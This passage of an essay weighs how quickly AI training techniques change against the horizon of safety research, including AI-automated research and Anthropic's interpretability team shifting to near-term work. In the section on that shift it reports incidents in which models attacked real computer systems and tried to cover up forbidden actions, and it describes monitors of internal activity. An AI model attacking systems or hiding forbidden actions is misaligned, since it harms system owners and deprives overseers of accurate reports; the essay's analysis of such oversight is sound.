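All these estimates are based on past techniques, and techniques may now be changing faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see data that outsiders can't. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, although he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

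Even if better methods are responsible for most of the growth, frontier models may not contain more new techniques each year, because "algorithmic progress" often covers anything that gets more capability out of the same computation, including better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model-building recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the computation needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12. Six years of better recipes, including changes to the architecture and optimizer, reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or about 20% a year.

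That's a fairly slow rate of change for the part a safety researcher has to predict. But the experiment was small and would have missed gains that appear only at large scale. It also covered only public recipes and left out reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Yet STaR had described a basic version of that technique in 2022, so a sudden jump in capability can come from a technique that researchers could already have studied.

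*nostalgebraist's Shortform* made a related argument in late 2026. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited AI agents that help with research. But improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents weren't good enough to explain it. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, the speed-up is weaker evidence that the foresight horizon has shrunk.

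A more recent change is harder to explain this way, because it concerns models before they undergo reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Outside researchers can see that something important may have changed, but they can't tell from the curve alone whether OpenAI found a new architecture, better data or something else, so they don't know what to study.

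Such secrecy lowers both p and q for outsiders. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, noted that they include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. People inside Anthropic can already study whatever those models contain. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If they do this with large training runs, they'll also notice techniques that look useless in a university's small experiments.

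#### When AI does the research

The bigger uncertainty is how much of this research AI will do. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that progress might accelerate as AI did more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

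The ages of DeepSeek-V4's techniques give a rough idea of how faster research would affect safety work. If techniques changed twice as fast, a project aimed three years ahead would face as much change as six years used to bring. Four of the model's ten specific versions were at least three years old at its release, and three were at least six years old. All ten broader techniques were at least six years old. At triple speed, the project would face nine years' worth of change. None of the specific versions were that old, but seven of the broader techniques were, and the transformer was less than two months short. Safety work on specific versions would therefore suffer sooner than work on broader techniques.

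So far the acceleration may be much smaller than that. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI's help with engineering had made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. At that rate, three years would bring as much progress as 3.6 years did before, which doesn't change the counts for DeepSeek-V4. But agents have improved quickly during 2026, so this estimate from earlier in the year may already be too low.

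Automation could also make it easier to choose a technique. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Agents that can do this could rebuild fifty published modifications and compare them at several model sizes, as Narang and colleagues did by hand at one size. Computing power would still limit how large the experiments could be. If faster invention cut p from 0.8 to 0.5 while automated retests raised q from 0.4 to 0.64, their product would stay the same, and so would the useful share. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the benefit would go mostly to people who can afford the retests.

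### Eighteen months at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

He gave several reasons. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work, including investigations of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. As models' reasoning becomes less readable, monitoring their internal activity directly becomes more urgent. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity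 into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. The team also found that its skills and tools transferred well to problems outside its old specialty, another sign that people can keep much of what they learned from a long project after abandoning its original goal.

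Lindsey's stated reasons for Anthropic's decision concern present needs and what has proved workable, not doubts about how engineers will build models in 2030, so the decision shouldn't be read as an estimate of the foresight horizon. His team also works inside the company that designs the models. If the team knows the next design for certain and has a 90% chance of choosing the relevant part, the formula gives a useful share of 46%, twice the figure for the outsider in the first example.

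An outside researcher who adopts the same 18-month horizon has the short deadline but lacks the inside knowledge. She might do better with slower, more general work, particularly if the large laboratories are leaving it to others. Ord recommends something like this for the field as a whole, with different people specialising in different horizons. Cammarata's essay offers another reason to do such work. If most units in a language model do have one main function, understanding a whole network may be more achievable than it seemed. But as testingthewaters pointed out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether methods for understanding networks work on architectures that the laboratories haven't published.
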